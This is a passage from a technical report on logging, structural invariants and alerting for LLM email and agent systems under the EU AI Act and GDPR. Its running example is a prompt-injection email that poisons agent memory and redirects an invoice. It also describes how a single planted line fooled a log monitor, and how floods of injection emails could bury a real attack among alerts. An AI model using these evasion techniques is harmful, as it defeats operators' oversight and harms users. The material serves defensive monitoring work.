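Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't prescribe hash chains or signatures. Providers (under Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (under Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

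These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. An ordinary email assistant probably falls into neither group.

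Keeping a complete log can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it and gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records conflict with these rules but don't resolve the problem. The operator can reduce it by setting separate retention periods for the records and the text, since most checks need only the records.

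### Erasing text without breaking the chain

The person who wrote an email to u17 may ask the operator to erase it. The operator can delete the text without changing r(i), and therefore h(i), because the log record contains only a hash and a pointer to the content store. If the record contained the email itself, deleting it would change the record and break every later check.

*aiAuthZ* uses this method for routine deletion. After the retention period, a program clears a row's encrypted text, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The row remains, and its hash still matches because the hash never covered the encrypted text.

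Copies in backups are harder to reach. If the operator encrypts each text with its own key, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, provided that no copy of the key survives. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives the key for each event from a key for the whole batch:

k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), event i),

where HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. This lets the operator give an auditor the keys to three events without exposing the rest. But destroying k(t, i) erases nothing, because anyone with K(t) can calculate it again. The operator has to destroy K(t) as well, and first re-encrypt the other texts in the batch that should survive. Independent random keys avoid this problem, at the cost of storing one key per text.

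Anyone with the operator's hashing key can still test guesses at the original text against the remaining hash. If the harness instead used a random value for each text, deleting that value prevents this. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because the answer depends on the country, the retention policy and what the remaining data reveal about a person.

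Records also contain personal data, such as the identifier u17 and the times of activity. The operator can't delete a record from the middle of the chain, but can delete all records up to r(k) once their retention period has passed. The remaining records stay verifiable if the operator keeps h(k) as the new starting value.

Here is what an investigator could still find out after the operator had erased the text of seg-41:

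| Question | After erasure |
|---|---|
| Did m-9 come from an outside email? | Yes, from the lineage |
| Did the gate use the wrong label? | Yes, from the labels |
| Did c-5 have u17's approval? | No; the record says "not required" |
| Was the email an attack or an honest change of address? | No answer |
| Did it contain invisible characters? | No answer |
| Would the model act the same way again? | No answer, because nobody can rebuild the input |
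| Is a copy from u17's mailbox genuine? | Only if the operator kept the key or random value behind the hash |

Erasing seg-41 doesn't remove the address from seg-44, m-9 or the arguments of c-5. The operator can use the lineage to find these copies, but has to erase each one separately. If u17 is disputing the payment, the operator may have grounds to keep them all until the dispute ends.

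## Invariants whose violation shows that a control has failed

When the harness stored the summary seg-44, it recorded an input with integrity label 0 and an output with integrity label 1. No legitimate step in the email assistant produces that combination, so a program can report a broken control by comparing the two labels, without reading the email. This rule is a structural invariant, a property that holds in every legitimate run if the controls work and that a program can check from recorded fields.

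### Four tests for an invariant

A rule has to pass four tests before an operator can treat a single violation as proof of a control failure:

- It holds in every legitimate run. If honest use sometimes breaks the rule, a violation shows only that something unusual happened.
- The recorded fields are enough to decide it. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable".
- It needs no model's judgement, because a model can be wrong and an attacker's text can mislead it.
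- The check doesn't take its answer from the control it is checking.

| Candidate rule | True of every legitimate run | Decided from recorded fields | No model's judgement | Independent of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No email scores above 0.9 on an injection classifier | No | Yes, if the log holds the score | No | Yes |
| The assistant emails only addresses it has used before | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
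| The gate's verdict on every stored entry is "admitted" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No summary has a higher label than its lowest-labelled source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the worked case, the third rule holds even though the protection failed, because the memory gate did admit m-9. Checking this rule would reveal that a gate never ran, but not that it ran with a false label.

A high classifier score for seg-41 would have indicated that the email resembled an attack, but a system whose controls all work can also receive such an email. Anomaly scores, which measure how far a run departs from the usual ones, have a similar limit. For example, Leong's check for unfamiliar recipients also flagged legitimate business emails. Both kinds of score can help an investigator decide where to look, but unlike the comparison of labels, they require the operator to pick a threshold that trades missed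 attacks against false alarms.

In runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running systems against formal rules, an invariant is a safety property, meaning it states that something bad never happens. Invariants suit a log because any violation occurs at a definite point in a finite record, and no later event can undo it. For example, the harness broke the label rule at step 6 of session s1. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the assistant answering every request. No finite log can prove that this property was violated, because the answer may still come. Adding a deadline of 24 hours turns it into a safety property, which can be checked if the log records times.

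"The attacker's email had no influence on this payment" doesn't fit either description. Influence is a difference between a run with the email and a run without it, and a log records only one of them. The label rule is a stricter substitute that can be checked on a single run, because it treats every source of a text as an influence on it.

### A catalogue of ten rules

The records for memory writes, retrievals and turns already contain most of the fields these rules need. L(x) is the integrity label of x, and R(a) is the set of agent a's rights.

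| Rule | Predicate | Fields | What failed if the rule is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | For every output o with inputs i: L(o) ≤ max(min L(i), E(o)), where E(o) is the label granted by a logged endorsement, or 0 without one | Labels of inputs and outputs; endorsements | Labelling |
| Admission | Every stored version of a memory entry has an earlier decision to admit it, with the same content hash | Entry, version and hash; decision and time | Memory gate |
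| Access | Every item in a turn's input belongs to the principal's tenant or to a shared collection, and the principal may read it | Input manifest; tenants; permissions at that time | Access filter |
| Block | No call starts while its latest verdict is "refused" | Call, argument hashes, verdicts, start of execution | Policy check in front of the tool |
| Approval count | For every approval α: N_admit(α) ≤ b(α), so executions started never exceed the uses granted | Approval, permitted uses, executions started | Approval service |
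| Delegation | R(sub-agent) ⊆ R(parent) when the parent hands over the task | Rights of both agents | Delegation check |
| Version | The hashes of the system prompt and tool definitions match the deployed release | Hashes in the input manifest; release list | Change control |
| Proposal | Every execution has an earlier proposal with the same identifier and argument hashes | Proposal and execution records | The harness's control of its tools |
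| Planted secret | No outgoing text contains a string that the operator planted as a trap | Tool arguments, answers and links; list of strings | Access filter or output filter, depending on the location |
| Sequence | Each record's number is one higher than the last in its session | Sequence numbers | Logging |

Most of these rules have exceptions, and each can miss some failures:

| Rule | Legitimate exceptions | Blind spot |
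|---|---|---|
| Label | u17 confirms the exact text | A wrong label on the original email |
| Admission | A logged import of entries from an older system | A gate that ran and decided wrongly |
| Access | Support staff with temporary access | Wrong permissions; another tenant's facts inside a permitted document |
| Block | u17 approves the call after the refusal, which creates a new verdict | The same action through another tool |
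| Approval count | A retry with a key that the mail service recognises | A call that the harness wrongly exempts from approval |
| Delegation | Rights over a file that the sub-agent created itself | A parent with too many rights; a sub-agent that gets its parent to act for it |
| Version | Two valid releases during a gradual rollout | A remote tool that changes its behaviour but not its definition |
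| Proposal | Scheduled jobs, if the harness logs a proposal for each | An action that leaves no execution record |
| Planted secret | The operator's own tests; a full export that u17 requested | Paraphrased text; a theft that doesn't include the string |
| Sequence | Records still in a local queue; a logged outage | Events that nobody tried to log; missing records at the end |

The log has to record each exception as an event. If an engineer adds m-9 to a list of entries that the checker ignores, nobody can later tell a justified exception from a convenient one. An endorsement should therefore record who raised the label, the hash of the exact text, and the label before and after. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that acquire new tools and skills after deployment, in which raising a label requires a separate permission that the model's standard memory tools cannot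 request.

The program that checks the access rule should work independently of the filter that enforces it. The retrieval record for m-9 contains the filter's verdict, "allowed", but the checker should ignore that field and compare the tenants and permissions itself. It needs the permissions as they stood at the time of the search, since u17 may have lost access to a document the next day.

The block rule can't rely on the call's identifier alone, because a retried call gets a new identifier. The checker can convert the call's arguments to a standard form and search for an earlier refused call whose arguments match. It will miss the retry if the agent also changes the recipient or the wording.

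The version rule works only if the harness puts text that changes, such as today's date, in its own segment. Otherwise the hash of the system prompt changes daily and every turn appears to break the rule.

### Planted secrets

A planted secret, or canary token, is a string that the operator puts where no legitimate task should copy it. Suppose the operator adds a fake supplier file to T2's documents and gives it a reference of 32 random hexadecimal characters. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such strings, so a chance match is practically impossible. If the reference appears in the input of a turn for u17, who belongs to T1, the access filter has let through another tenant's document.

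What a match proves depends on where the operator planted the string. If the string was in u17's own mailbox and appears in an email to a stranger, any check on outgoing data has failed. If it was in the system prompt, protected only by an instruction to keep it secret, its appearance in an answer is a policy violation but not a control failure.

A planted email address can also reveal leaks that the harness never logged. The operator sets up an otherwise unused address and puts it in the invented supplier file. Any message sent there comes from someone who has obtained the file or a copy.

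The absence of a match is much weaker evidence than a match, because the text may leave in an encoded form. The common base64 encoding turns every three bytes into four characters, so one string has three encoded forms, depending on its position in the text. A search can include all three, but a model can also spell the string backwards or split it between two links. An attacker who expects a trap can tell the model to leave out random-looking references, so an ordinary-looking address is a better planted secret than a row of hexadecimal characters. A planted secret would not have helped in the worked case, because the attacker received only one genuine invoice.

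### The catalogue applied to the worked case

| Rule | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Broken | seg-44 has label 1; its only source, seg-41, has label 0 |
| Admission | Kept | The gate admitted m-9 under rule 12 |
| Access | Kept | The filter refused T2's document d-7, which never reached the input |
| Block | Kept | The policy check allowed c-5 |
| Approval count | Kept | The harness used no approval |
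| Delegation | Kept | The assistant used no sub-agent |
| Version | Kept | All hashes match the release |
| Proposal | Kept | The arguments of c-5 are the same in both records |
| Planted secret | Kept | The invoice contained no planted string |
| Sequence | Kept | No number is missing |

Only the label rule exposes the fault. The harness stored seg-44 at 09:14:07 and saved m-9 two seconds later, so a program that checked the log hourly would have been too late to prevent the memory write but early enough to stop the invoice.

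Where the alarm appears depends on how far back the checker looks. A checker that compares m-9 only with its direct source, seg-44, finds no violation there, since both have label 1. A checker that follows the lineage to seg-41 finds additional violations at m-9 and at the recipient of c-5. Comparing only direct sources leads an investigator straight to the faulty step, while the longer comparison gives the operator another chance to detect the failure if the harness lost the first record.

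Suppose the harness stored seg-44 without its list of inputs. The label rule could no longer be checked, but a carelessly written checker would report that it holds. In Python, for example, `all()` returns `True` for an empty list, so code that tests whether the summary's label is no higher than the labels of all its inputs would accept a summary with no recorded inputs. A bug that drops lineage would then keep the most useful rule in the catalogue from reporting violations.

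Every summary has at least one source, and the harness can always identify a summary's sources when it calls the model. "Every summary lists at least one input" is therefore a structural invariant too, and a violation should raise its own alarm. The same applies to any field that the harness can always fill in. The alarm should report a missing field, not a false label, because the two come from different bugs.

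If the mail-reading tool had given seg-41 the label 1 when the email arrived, the attack would have succeeded without violating any of the ten rules. The operator can catch this error with a table that assigns a fixed label to each tool's results, with 0 for everything the mail reader returns. For every incoming segment, the checker identifies the tool from the call that the harness logged and compares the segment's label with the one in the table.

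### A monitor on logs without approvals

The figure of 29.3 percent of harmless runs flagged, which Shah and Kathrotia cite as a warning about poor logs, comes from an experiment with recorded runs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, passed the runs through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. All five of their general rules require an earlier approval for some kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing devices and settings. The rule for deletions is

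□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "at every point in the log" and ◆ means "at some earlier point".

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection in office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1 percent) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 22.0 to 37.8 percent). None of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, so the condition after the arrow was never true, and the rules amounted to a list of risky tools. In the banking tasks, where honest users routinely move money, they flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs.

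AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and then lets it work alone, so nobody can approve anything. An extra field in the log would not have changed that. Even legitimate runs therefore break the rules, so the rules cannot serve as invariants. Legitimate runs would also break a rule that requires approval for every email if an operator's assistant sends routine emails without asking.

Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. They found explicit permission before a change in 1,039 runs, or 52.5 percent. Since 88.7 percent of the runs contained a change, the search found permission in only about 59 percent of the runs that needed it. The transcripts' wording alone doesn't show whether the agents often skipped the confirmation or the search missed many confirmations.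 A logged approval identifier would show whether the user had confirmed the change.

The five rules depend only on the order of events, so the missing timestamps did not cause the false alarms. But without timestamps, Kekatos and colleagues could not test rules with deadlines, so they had to write their own short logs. These show that under a rule that lets consent expire after a day, the same export passes 12 hours after consent and fails 48 hours after it.

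#### One planted line

Kekatos and colleagues also tried a more specific rule for banking, which flags a transfer only if the recipient's account has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In one pair of runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money, so only the transaction history distinguishes the runs. In the honest run, the agent pays a supplier whose account is in that history, while in the attacked run it pays an account that appears only in the text of an email.

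The share of harmless banking runs flagged fell from 44.0 to 24.0 percent (from 11 to 6 of 25), but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The rule is better than a list of risky tools, but it is not an invariant, because people do pay new suppliers.

The first version of this rule recognised a known account by the form of the text, such as an account number after the word "recipient". Kekatos and colleagues added one line in that form to the text of each flagged run. The rule then no longer flagged the transfer in 94.0 percent of 403 banking runs. A similar line stopped 99.0 percent of 203 emails to outside addresses from being flagged. Mentioning the same account in an ordinary sentence had no effect. No model took part in the replay, so the line affected only the monitor.

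The repaired rule accepted an account only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had issued. The planted lines then hid nothing, and the rule flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The two versions gave identical results on logs without planted lines, so an operator who tested only on ordinary traffic could not have told which was safe.

The repair doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. The rule for emails has another gap that matters for an email assistant, because it treats an address as known if it appeared in the "from" field of an earlier tool result. If the attacker had sent seg-41 from the address that was to receive the invoices, the rule would probably have accepted that address as a known contact. The table of fixed labels gives the mail reader's responses 0 because even a genuine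 response can contain text that a stranger chose.

### Invariants from finance and from an agent runtime

Guda and colleagues propose five invariants for the agents in their credit system. Most are harder to check independently than they sound.

| Invariant | What must hold for each case | What a check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| C1, continuity | Every step carries the case identifier, and the numbering has no gaps | A step logged under the wrong case |
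| C2, least privilege | Every tool call uses a right that the agent's role and workflow allow | A role with too many rights |
| C3, current policy | Every policy used was approved and in effect at the time | Wrong dates in the policy store |
| C4, redaction | No personal data reaches the model | Data that the detector fails to recognise |
| C5, reconstruction | The log yields the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind the decision | A wrong decision with complete records |

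C4 may fail two of the four tests. Recognising personal data in free text can require a model, and if the checker uses the same detector that did the redaction, it repeats that detector's mistakes. C5 tests the log itself, much like the rule that every summary must list an input.

A program checks each case and returns "complete", "incomplete" or "failed", and a person reviews every case not marked "complete". Guda and colleagues prove that the result is "complete" exactly when all five invariants hold. The proof assumes that no tool or model call bypasses the logged route, that the log has every field the rules need, that the permissions, policy data and redaction checks are correct, and that nobody has altered the log. They consider the first assumption the most likely to fail in practice.

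Although the status "failed" is supposed to mean that an invariant was broken, and "incomplete" that evidence is missing, the last step of the published algorithm returns "incomplete" when an invariant doesn't hold. A tool call outside the agent's rights would therefore get the same status as a case with a missing policy record. The applicant is no worse off, because a person reviews the case either way, but an operator who set an alarm only for "failed" would miss the control failure.

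The outdated policy that made these agents demand unnecessary checks shows that C3 depends on its data. The compliance team had changed the policy, but nobody had yet approved the new version for the document store, so the agents kept using the old one. Guda and colleagues class this as a violation of C3. A checker that took its dates from the same store would probably have missed it. They suggest taking the dates from the compliance team instead, and sending cases to a person as soon as a newer version is waiting for approval.

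Zhang builds Agent libOS around four invariants, which concern changes to the agent and effects on the outside world:

- A new tool, skill or sub-agent gives the agent no new rights over existing resources.
- Every call to an outside service passes all the required checks, including permission, task limits, approval and budget. If the call sends data out, the recipient must also be cleared for that data.
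- A record of the intended action exists before the first outside call, and every action that the runtime marks as finished has links to its approvals, events and resource use.
- After a crash, the runtime doesn't repeat a call whose outcome is unknown.

The finance invariants have no equivalent of Agent libOS's rule about crashes, although their log does show when a tool call started and never finished. Agent libOS does not require, as the finance invariants do, that an auditor be able to find every factor in a decision from one case identifier. Both designs limit what an agent may do and require a record of what it does.

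Zhang states the exceptions. For example, one read-only check of a Git repository may run before the runtime has recorded an intention. An agent may also receive rights over an object it has just created, which is why the delegation rule above has the same exception.

Zhang then removed controls one at a time and ran 33 scripted tasks, without a real model:

| Version of Agent libOS | Unauthorised effects |
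|---|---|
| Complete | 0 of 119 |
| Without separate memory areas for each process | 2 of 121 |
| Without reduced rights for copied processes | 1 of 120 |
| Without approval checks at the point of action | 0 of 118 |

The tasks are a small, chosen set, so the counts don't predict rates in use, but they do show that a missing control can change outcomes very little. An operator watching averages would hardly have noticed one bad effect in 120, whereas a rule that compares the rights of parent and child can identify it. Removing the approval checks caused no unauthorised effects in these tasks, so only a rule that requires a logged decision for every call would have shown that the control was gone.

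### Harm that breaks no structural rule

An attacker can do damage without breaking any of the ten rules. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks that combine harmless-looking tool calls, and about 29 percent of them are harmful only because of what a text means. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to R-Judge, a set of agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6 percent) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3 percent). Many of the unsafe records contained bad advice or disclosed private facts, which no comparison of identifiers can detect. Guda and colleagues also acknowledge that their invariants miss an agent that uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose.

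One reply is that the rules test controls, and that an operator needs other means to find harm that no control was meant to stop. This is fair as far as the definition goes, because a control alarm about T1's forwarded customer list would send an engineer to look for a bug that doesn't exist.

The reply is weaker as a description of how people read dashboards, because ten rules with no violations look like good news even if the assistant is sending customer lists to strangers. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which the same fixed rules covered many attacks on some models and few on others, depending on whether the attacks followed a few recurring patterns. Duties that an agent neglects are also hard to find. In a test they cite on coding and terminal tasks, off-the-shelf models detected at most 49 percent of the neglected duties. The operator can turn some duties into structural rules by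 adding a deadline, such as "the assistant reports a failed payment within an hour", but must know the duty beforehand.

### Labels that spread to everything

Under the label rule, a single outside email is enough to make a whole summary untrusted. Suppose one turn in ten brings in outside text, independently of the others. The chance that a summary of 20 turns contains none is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percent. An email assistant reads outside text in nearly every session, so almost all its summaries would get label 0. The gate would then ask u17 to confirm nearly every memory entry.

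None of the ten rules detects this problem, because the label rule never flags a label for being too low. The rule can fail through its exception for endorsed text. Users who have to confirm everything stop reading the questions, and an operator who gets complaints may start endorsing text automatically. The log then shows a valid endorsement for every raised label, and a poisoned summary passes. The operator should therefore count endorsements by person and by program, and treat the use of a program to endorse text from outside sources as a change to the control.

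Shah and Kathrotia list four ways to keep labels from spreading:

- **Separate summaries.** The harness summarises trusted and untrusted turns separately.
- **Lineage for each claim.** u17's own preferences keep label 1 even if the same summary also mentions an email.
- **Placeholders.** The harness replaces old tool results with a short marker instead of summarising them. In a coding benchmark that they cite, this solved as many tasks as summaries did, at lower cost.
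- **Variables.** The model sees only a name such as "address-7", and the harness inserts the real text when it runs a tool.

Variables would have worked well in this case, because the attacker's address would have kept its label 0 in the variable. Rule 7 requires approval for recipients taken from outside text, so the system would have asked u17 before sending the invoice. Variables don't help when the model has to read the text, as it must to summarise an email.

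Shah and Kathrotia argue for these remedies but do not measure how much each one reduces the spread. They cite RTBAS, which uses models to decide which earlier text an action depends on. RTBAS stopped all targeted attacks in AgentDojo with a small loss of usefulness. But a label that rests on a model's judgement fails one of the four tests, so a violation based on it no longer proves that a control has failed. Zhang's Agent libOS, by contrast, never lowers a sensitivity label just because the model seems not to have used some text. A person can permit one particular transfer without changing the label. This keeps the rule simple but leaves more decisions to people.

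### Enforcing a rule or raising an alarm

The harness could run the comparison that detects seg-44's wrong label before storing the summary, and correct the label to 0. The gate would then have prompted u17 about the new address, and the operator would not have needed an alarm. Eight of the ten rules depend only on facts available to the harness before it acts, so it can enforce them. It can also search outgoing text for planted secrets, but only if the text passes through the harness. A gap in the sequence numbers becomes visible only after a record has gone missing.

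Enforcement is better wherever a rule has no unlisted exceptions, because preventing the false label is much easier than recovering an invoice. The replay study gives a rough idea of the benefit. In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the five rules flagged a call before the final harmful one, and in another 17.7 percent the rules flagged only the harmful call itself. These figures are an upper limit on what blocking with those rules could have prevented, because a blocked agent may try another way, and nobody reran the agents. The same rules would have interrupted 29.3 percent of harmless runs, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for choosing which runs a person should review.

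A rule violation should raise an alarm even if the harness corrects it. If the harness has to correct the label on seg-44, the labelling code has a bug, which may also affect text that the comparison doesn't cover. The harness should log both the original label and the corrected one.

The enforcing code can also fail, as the memory gate did when it applied the right rule to a false label. A second check is useful only if it doesn't share the fault. It should run as a separate program on the stored records and should not call the harness's labelling function, which would produce the same wrong answer. Checkers that share an input are less independent than they look. Kekatos and colleagues ran four monitors on the STAC attacks, and all four flagged the same 347 attacks. Because the monitors all read the same converted log, their agreement could not reveal an error in the conversion.

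The conversion for AgentDojo contained two errors. The program recognised approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", so it counted tools with "Slack" in their names as approvals. It also misread some tools that only look things up. Correcting both errors raised the share of successful attacks detected from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

The independent checker may report no violations for months, either because enforcement works or because the checker has stopped working. The operator can distinguish the two by introducing a deliberate fault, just as guardscope, before each test, sends an action that a control must deny. For example, a program could write one summary with a false label every day in a test tenant with invented emails. If no alarm follows, the operator has to repair the checker and rerun it on every record since the last successful test.

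## Deciding what pages an operator

If the checker reports the false label on seg-44 at once, the operator has nine days to remove m-9 before the assistant emails the invoice, but somebody has to act on the report. The surest way to get a response is a page, an alert that interrupts a person. People respond to pages only while most of them report real violations, and whether they do depends heavily on how rare violations are.

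### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the assistant handles one million turns a day and 20 of them break the operator's rules. The operator compares two detectors. A classifier catches 99 percent of the violations but also flags 0.5 percent of harmless turns. An invariant catches 60 percent and raises one false alarm in ten million turns. These rates are illustrative assumptions.

| Per day | Classifier | Invariant |
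|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 19.8 | 12 |
| Violations missed | 0.2 | 8 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.4% | 99% |

If engineers spent five minutes on each of the classifier's alarms, they would need about 418 working hours a day.

The last row of the table comes from Bayes' theorem. With V for a violation and A for an alarm,

P(V | A) = P(V) · P(A | V) ÷ [P(V) · P(A | V) + P(not V) · P(A | not V)].

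The share of the classifier's alarms that are real is 0.00002 × 0.99 ÷ (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.005), or about 0.4 percent. Harmless turns outnumber violations by 50,000 to one, so the false-alarm rate largely determines this share. Catching every violation instead of 99 percent would add 0.2 real alarms a day and leave the 5,000 false ones. For half of its alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about one harmless turn in 50,000, which is 1/250 of its current rate.

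Axelsson (1999) made this argument about break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small site that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusive record and flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, the share would fall to about 2 percent. Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore such a detector, even if they had time to check every alarm. Axelsson also assumed the number of intrusions, and called for measurements to replace that assumption.

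The invariant raises few false alarms, but it misses the eight violations a day that break no structural rule, such as the forwarding of T1's customer list. An operator who pages only on invariants has to find those violations by slower methods.

A false-alarm rate of one in ten million is also hard to confirm. If a rule raises no false alarm in n harmless turns, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so confirming a rate this low takes 30 million turns, or a month of this traffic. The result may not hold the month after, because an invariant's false alarms tend to come in bursts. A new feature with an unlisted exception could break a rule thousands of times in a day. Axelsson warns designers against any rule that harmless activity might trigger, including activity that doesn't exist yet when they write the rule.

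### Pages, tickets and counts

*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by engineers who run Google's services, recommends paging an operator only for new, urgent problems that require both action and thought, rather than a routine response. According to the chapter, a person can react with urgency only a few times a day before becoming fatigued. Problems that can wait become tickets, which an engineer handles during working hours.

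For the email assistant, the events could be divided like this:

| Response | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Page | A broken invariant | One case proves that a control has failed, and the next may cause harm |
| Page | No signal from the log or the checker | Nobody can tell whether the controls are working |
| Ticket | Undecidable verdicts | The log format needs a repair, which can usually wait |
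| Ticket | Drift, such as a rise in automatic endorsements | The cause may be harmless, and finding it takes time |
| Count only | Attacks that a control blocked | The control worked, so there is nothing to repair |

Some undecidable verdicts need a page, such as those caused by a summary without recorded inputs. A rule that has been undecidable since the operator designed the log can wait until morning. The checker should wait for the usual delivery time to pass before paging about a gap in the sequence numbers.

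Blocked attacks are worth counting because a sudden drop can reveal a fault. If the memory gate normally rejects 300 entries a day and today rejects none, either the attacks have stopped or the gate has failed. The operator can find out which within minutes by sending the gate an entry that it should reject.

Google's guidance was written for outages and doesn't fit security controls perfectly. It favors alerts on symptoms that users notice, but u17 would notice nothing until the invoice went to the wrong address. It also suggests considering whether to remove alert rules used less than once a quarter, but an alert on an invariant may not fire for a year if the system is healthy. The chapter makes an exception for security audits of narrowly defined components, and the ten rules fit that description.

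The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) provides a closer precedent. Under requirement 10.7.2, reproduced in WithPCI's *Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed promptly*, the failure of a critical control must trigger an alert, whether or not anyone has exploited the failure. The guidance gives the example of a firewall that erases its rules or goes offline. Critical controls include access controls, audit logging and the mechanisms that review audit logs, so a checker that stops reporting also counts as a failure. The requirement has applied to every organisation the standard covers since 31 March 2025. An email assistant that doesn't handle card data is normally outside the standard's scope, but its operator can adopt the same rule.

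Suspicious behaviour that breaks no invariant usually belongs in a ticket. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe how the monitoring company Datadog watches its own agents with a product it sells. One detection looks for sessions that contain both a prompt resembling attempted data theft and sensitive tool output. Datadog counts only credentials and certain personal data as sensitive, because ordinary email addresses appear in routine work. A match doesn't prove that data left the company, so responders have to find another event that does.

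Levine and colleagues also treat unusual behaviour as a lead rather than evidence of an attack, and advise against raising a security alert just because costs or token use have grown. Their account comes from a vendor and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The advice is sensible given the arithmetic above, but a detection limited to one session would have missed the connection between s1 and s2.

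### Repeated alarms and deliberate floods

A bug in the labelling code can break the label rule every time an email arrives. The operator needs one page about the bug, not one for each email. The checker can therefore group violations by the broken rule, the component at fault and its version, and add later cases to the count. It should page again if:

- another rule breaks
- the fault reaches another tenant
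- the count grows tenfold
- the violation returns after a repair
- nobody acknowledges the page within, say, 15 minutes

The grouping must not depend on anything an attacker can choose, such as the sender or the subject line. If each sender had a separate group, an attacker with a thousand addresses could cause a thousand pages. Grouping by subject line would let an attacker hide a new attack in an old group by copying the subject line of an incident that an engineer had dismissed as harmless.

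A flood of hostile email doesn't page the operator while the controls work, because blocked attacks are only counted. If classifier detections triggered pages, an attacker could send 5,000 emails containing well-known injection phrases and slip in the real attack while engineers were busy. Axelsson mentions a similar trick with burglar alarms, which intruders do better to defeat in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

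An attacker who finds a real fault can still trigger it repeatedly. Any rate limit should apply only to notifications, so the log keeps every record and verdict. Each rule also needs its own limit, or a flood of label violations could delay the page about a log that has stopped receiving records. When a rule reaches its limit, the harness can stop memory writes and outgoing email for the affected tenants without waiting for a person.

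Too many genuine alarms can cause the same problem. Google describes a period when the team running its Bigtable database received so many pages and email alerts that it often missed the problems affecting users. The team temporarily relaxed its performance target, switched off the email alerts and used the time to fix the causes. If legitimate runs keep breaking one of the assistant's rules, the operator should turn that rule's pages into tickets until someone corrects the rule, and log the change.

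Some agents have good reason to read or repeat attack text. u17 may ask the assistant whether an email looks like a scam, and a security team's agent may regularly summarise attacks. The structural rules compare labels and identifiers, so such text doesn't trigger them. Text classifiers need a separate policy for these agents. Datadog has such a policy for models that score other agents' conversations, which may contain instructions to ignore the scoring rules. These instructions could distort a score, but the models can't call tools or act for a user.

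The operator should tie any exemption to the agent's registered identity and its lack of tools. An attacker could easily abuse an exemption based on wording by writing "example of an attack" above a real one. If an engineer later gives the agent a tool, the exemption should end automatically.

Alerts can also cause problems if an agent reads them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that saved a system alert in its chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and told the user to give a background program full disk access. Alerts should therefore go through a channel that agents can't read. They also shouldn't quote the email that triggered them, since the engineer's own tools may pass that text to another model.

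### When the checks themselves fail

Wu's study covers a single assistant that had been running on one Mac since March 2026. By June it had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of the code) and 827 checks grouped under 90 invariants. Wu examined 22 incidents from April to June, all ordinary faults rather than attacks, in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal.

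In one incident, 67 checks belonging to 21 invariants had tested nothing for months. Their code was stored under one field name, but the program that ran them read another, so it ran an empty string each time, which cannot fail, and reported a pass. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass.

Another bug affected the daily summary, which counted only checks with the result "fail". Crashed checks had the result "error", so the summary omitted them and reported that all invariants held. The email assistant's checker can avoid both bugs by reporting how many records it examined and how many verdicts of each kind it reached. A crashed check should count as undecidable, and a check that examined no records should not count as a pass.

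The alarms also failed. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant's gateway, a quiet-hours setting suppressed both alert channels, including the emergency one. A monitoring program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway worked. A separate watchdog program was down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Wu now has an independent job check the age of a file that the watchdog regularly updates, and reports gateway failures by a route that doesn't use the gateway.

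An operator can test the whole path from fault to phone in three ways:

| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Store a summary with a false label in a test tenant | A page arrives | The checker or the alert path is broken |
| Propose a memory entry that the gate must refuse | The log shows the refusal | The gate or its logging is broken |
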